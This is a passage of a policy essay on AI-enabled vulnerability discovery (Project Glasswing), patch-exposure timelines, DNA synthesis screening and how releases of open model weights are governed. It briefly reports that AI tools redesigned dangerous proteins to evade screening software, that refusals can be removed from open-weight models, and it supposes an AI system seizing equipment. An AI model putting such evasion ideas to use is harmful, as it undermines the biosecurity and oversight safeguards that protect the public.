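Anthropic put the first half of this plan into practice in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, whose partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, used Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

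A progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The report doesn't give a total for fixes to the flaws that partners found.

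More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 had been patched. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws not yet patched. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026, which covers flaws of every severity, shows where the work was piling up.

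| Stage | Flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

About seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch. Another 31,590 candidates had not had outside review. Even if the firms had done all their reviewing in the seven months since April, finishing at the same pace would take almost three more years.

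Anthropic may be undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. But a patch doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it, and the dashboard doesn't measure installation.

The security company VulnCheck is much less impressed with the project. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. He also finds 1,654 duplicates and only 15 new fixes between early September and early November.

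According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers with a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. This moves work from a rich company to people who are often unpaid. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of reviewed findings. One project isn't a fair sample, but curl's results suggest that this rate may be a poor guide to unreviewed findings.

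Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also mean that early repair worked, since publicly catalogued flaws are more likely than secret ones to have a patch. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to know what attackers would have found with the same model if there had been no warning.

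### A timeline for repairs

Let g be the number of months between defenders getting a capability and an open model matching it, and R the number of months until a repair reaches most systems. Most systems then remain exposed for:

R − g months, or not at all if R is smaller than g

If open models catch up after four months and a repair takes six, two months of exposure remain. The table shows what changes the length of that exposure. All the repair times are invented.

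| Case | Open model catches up (g) | Repair reaches most systems (R) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Repairs take half as long | 4 months | 3 months | None |
| Open models take longer to catch up | 7 months | 6 months | None |
| A rival copies the model quickly | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Old hospital equipment | 4 months | 18 months | 14 months |

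Writing patches faster saves little time if most of the delay lies in other steps. Suppose that, of the six months, finding a flaw takes one month, checking and reporting it takes two, writing the patch takes half a month, and getting users to install it takes two and a half. Writing the patch twice as fast would save about a week. Doubling the speed of both installation and the checking and reporting step would save two and a quarter months, which is enough to close the gap.

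A head start that is too short to repair every system can still prevent most of the harm. If repairs reach systems at a steady rate over the six months, a third of systems are still unrepaired when the open model appears at month four. These stay exposed for another month on average, which is a third of a month when averaged over all systems. If the open model had appeared on the first day, the average over all systems would have been three months, so waiting removes almost 90 per cent of the exposure.

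Attackers can learn about a flaw without the open model, by comparing the patched software with the old version to see what changed. A hospital that is slow to install updates may therefore be in danger as soon as the patch comes out, whichever models are available.

R depends heavily on who owns the code. Anthropic's business customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the company launched a scanning tool for them. Anthropic attributes this speed mainly to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers. This suggests that funding maintainers might shorten exposure more than getting better at finding flaws. Yet the April announcement promised up to $100 million in model usage credits and only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

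Buterin also suggests speeding up installation by making owners legally liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would have a strong reason to install updates. But a public hospital with old machines may not be able to afford the updates or the damages, so the rule would work best if governments also paid for some of the repairs.

### Screening orders for DNA

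In biology, people can build some defences without waiting for a new model, such as the screening of DNA orders. A laboratory that needs DNA usually orders it from a specialist company. Companies that screen orders use software to compare them with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a close match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and can refuse the order.

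The order looks the same whether the customer planned the work with Claude, an open model or a textbook. Screening therefore keeps working after a developer publishes a model's weights, even if someone has removed the model's refusals. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, screening is a way to avoid harmful use by controlling something the attacker needs.

The legal duty to screen has developed slowly. Under a 2024 US federal framework, scientists with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen. A condition on research funding doesn't cover private buyers, who are harder to check. In May 2025, a presidential order called for revising or replacing the framework. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

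Tests have found serious gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers, so the study doesn't show how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous.

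The Microsoft result shows that screening can improve quickly when someone finds a weakness. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier, so voluntary screening by most of the industry protects much less than the share of companies taking part would suggest. Benchtop DNA printers could let buyers avoid suppliers' screening, unless manufacturers build screening into the machines. Screening also can't catch someone who works with natural samples and never orders DNA.

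Other defences work later, after someone has released a pathogen. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that is stopped within two months because sewage monitoring gives early warning, filtered air slows the spread, and ordinary medical facilities can make a vaccine from published instructions. His story isn't evidence that these measures would work that well. Air filters do have an advantage over software patches, because they work against many diseases, including ones nobody has identified.

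Defenders need access to a powerful model to find the flaws it could exploit, but installing air filters doesn't require one. A four-month head start is therefore much more useful for cybersecurity than for biology, where laws and buildings take years to change. For a model that could help start a pandemic, the defences would have to be well advanced before the developer finished training it. Otherwise the developer would have to delay release for years, and few rivals are likely to wait that long.

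### Who decides when to stop waiting

Anthropic has not tied the release of any weights to the progress of Glasswing. In May it said it would make models like Mythos Preview generally available once it had much stronger safeguards, and in June it released Fable 5, a hosted model with such safeguards. The release date didn't depend on how many flaws had been repaired, and customers never received the weights. The project tests whether early access helps defenders, but not whether a company would give up control afterwards.

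Software always has more flaws, so a developer can always find a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. A fairer rule would set the conditions for release in advance and have an outside party check them. For cybersecurity, an independent body could run the model against current versions of an agreed list of important programs. If the model found few new serious flaws, and surveys showed that most users had installed the earlier patches, the developer would publish the weights.

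Such a test would miss software that isn't on the list, and like any test of open weights, it would have to cover fine-tuned versions. The body could also set a default release date, which the developer could postpone only by showing evidence of a specific danger. Without a default date, a restriction meant to apply "at least at first" could easily become permanent.

In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. Such a body would help choose defenders and coordinate repairs, but it would do little to disperse power over AI unless it also helped decide when the restrictions end.

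### Whether other developers will wait

Delaying the release of a model's weights achieves little if another developer publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in July 2025 that one company could publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to open. There was no common standard for deciding which models to open. They also criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

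Buterin thinks attempts to slow technology down are unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. But he takes seriously the objection that defenders may not have enough time if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. His first answer is liability. If he were convinced the world needed something stronger, he would want a way to cut the available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

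Under one version of this idea, industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could authorise some machines and leave out others. The keys for sealed hardware lack this safeguard, since a provider could withhold them from a single hospital.

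Buterin's pause would lengthen g for everyone without giving anyone the power to single out individual users. But any one of the three bodies could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, and defenders would lose most of their computing power like everyone else. The pause also requires new hardware and an agreement between rival governments, so it is at best a plan for future emergencies. Buterin warns that governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

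For now, developers could agree to hold back only the most capable models, and for a shorter time. Bernardi and colleagues note that rules for whichever models are leading at the time may stay feasible for longer than rules with a fixed threshold, because they always cover only a few developers. An agreement among only American companies would leave out the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open models.

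### Who gets the head start

Glasswing gave early access to several of the world's richest companies. This was reasonable because a flaw in a major operating system or web browser affects far more people than a flaw in a small company's website. Anthropic, for example, found a way to forge security certificates using a flaw in wolfSSL, a software library used on billions of devices. Repairing that flaw could protect people who had never heard of the project.

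But the partners also received benefits they didn't have to share. Some of them sell security products, and months of access to an exceptional model could help them improve those products before their competitors. Everyone else had to deal with the results. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance expected security teams to be overwhelmed by patches and AI-discovered flaws in the near term. A small clinic without a security team benefits from those patches only if somebody installs them.

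*Asymmetry by Design* has the same problem, because it generally requires organisations to have more security expertise as models become more dangerous, so the least protected are the last to qualify. One of its remedies is to let whoever controls the model test other organisations' defences for them. A school could learn about its weaknesses without getting the model, though it would have to let an outsider attack its network. If a government ran the service, it would also learn about the weaknesses of everyone who used it.

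A fairer programme would require partners to share their tools and findings, and would pay for repairs at organisations that can't afford them. Anthropic has started to do some of this by offering the project's tools to qualifying customers and supporting a foundation that helps open-source maintainers. It says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it hopes to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders". Many reported flaws were still unpatched in November, so the advantage so far belongs mainly to defenders with enough staff to act on what the model finds.

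### What DNA suppliers can and cannot control

Screening gives DNA suppliers some power over lawful users too. A supplier could refuse a legitimate virologist because its staff don't know her university, or a government could order suppliers to refuse every laboratory in a country it dislikes. Suppliers also learn which sequences their customers are working on, which may be commercially valuable information. A wrongly refused scientist needs reasons and an independent appeal just as much as someone who has lost access to an AI model.

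The power to refuse DNA orders is still much narrower than a model provider's power, because a refused order delays one line of research and leaves the scientist free to use AI for everything else. Most people never order DNA, so screening doesn't affect them. Suppliers could also send only the flagged orders to an outside reviewer, which would be far less work than reviewing chatbot conversations.

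Many harmful uses of AI have no similar control point. Someone who makes fake intimate images of a classmate doesn't have to order anything from a supplier, and Bernardi and colleagues report that people have already used open models to do this. Social media companies can remove the images and courts can punish the person responsible, but neither can fully undo the harm. Propaganda and fraud are also hard to stop in advance, although banks can block suspicious payments and, in extreme cases, governments can rerun an election.

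Surveillance is even harder to defend against. A government that uses an open model to sort through its citizens' messages already has the messages and the computers, and the usual defenders, such as the police and the national security agencies, may be running the system. Encryption can keep some messages out of their reach, but waiting a few more months to publish the weights would do little to protect citizens from such a government.
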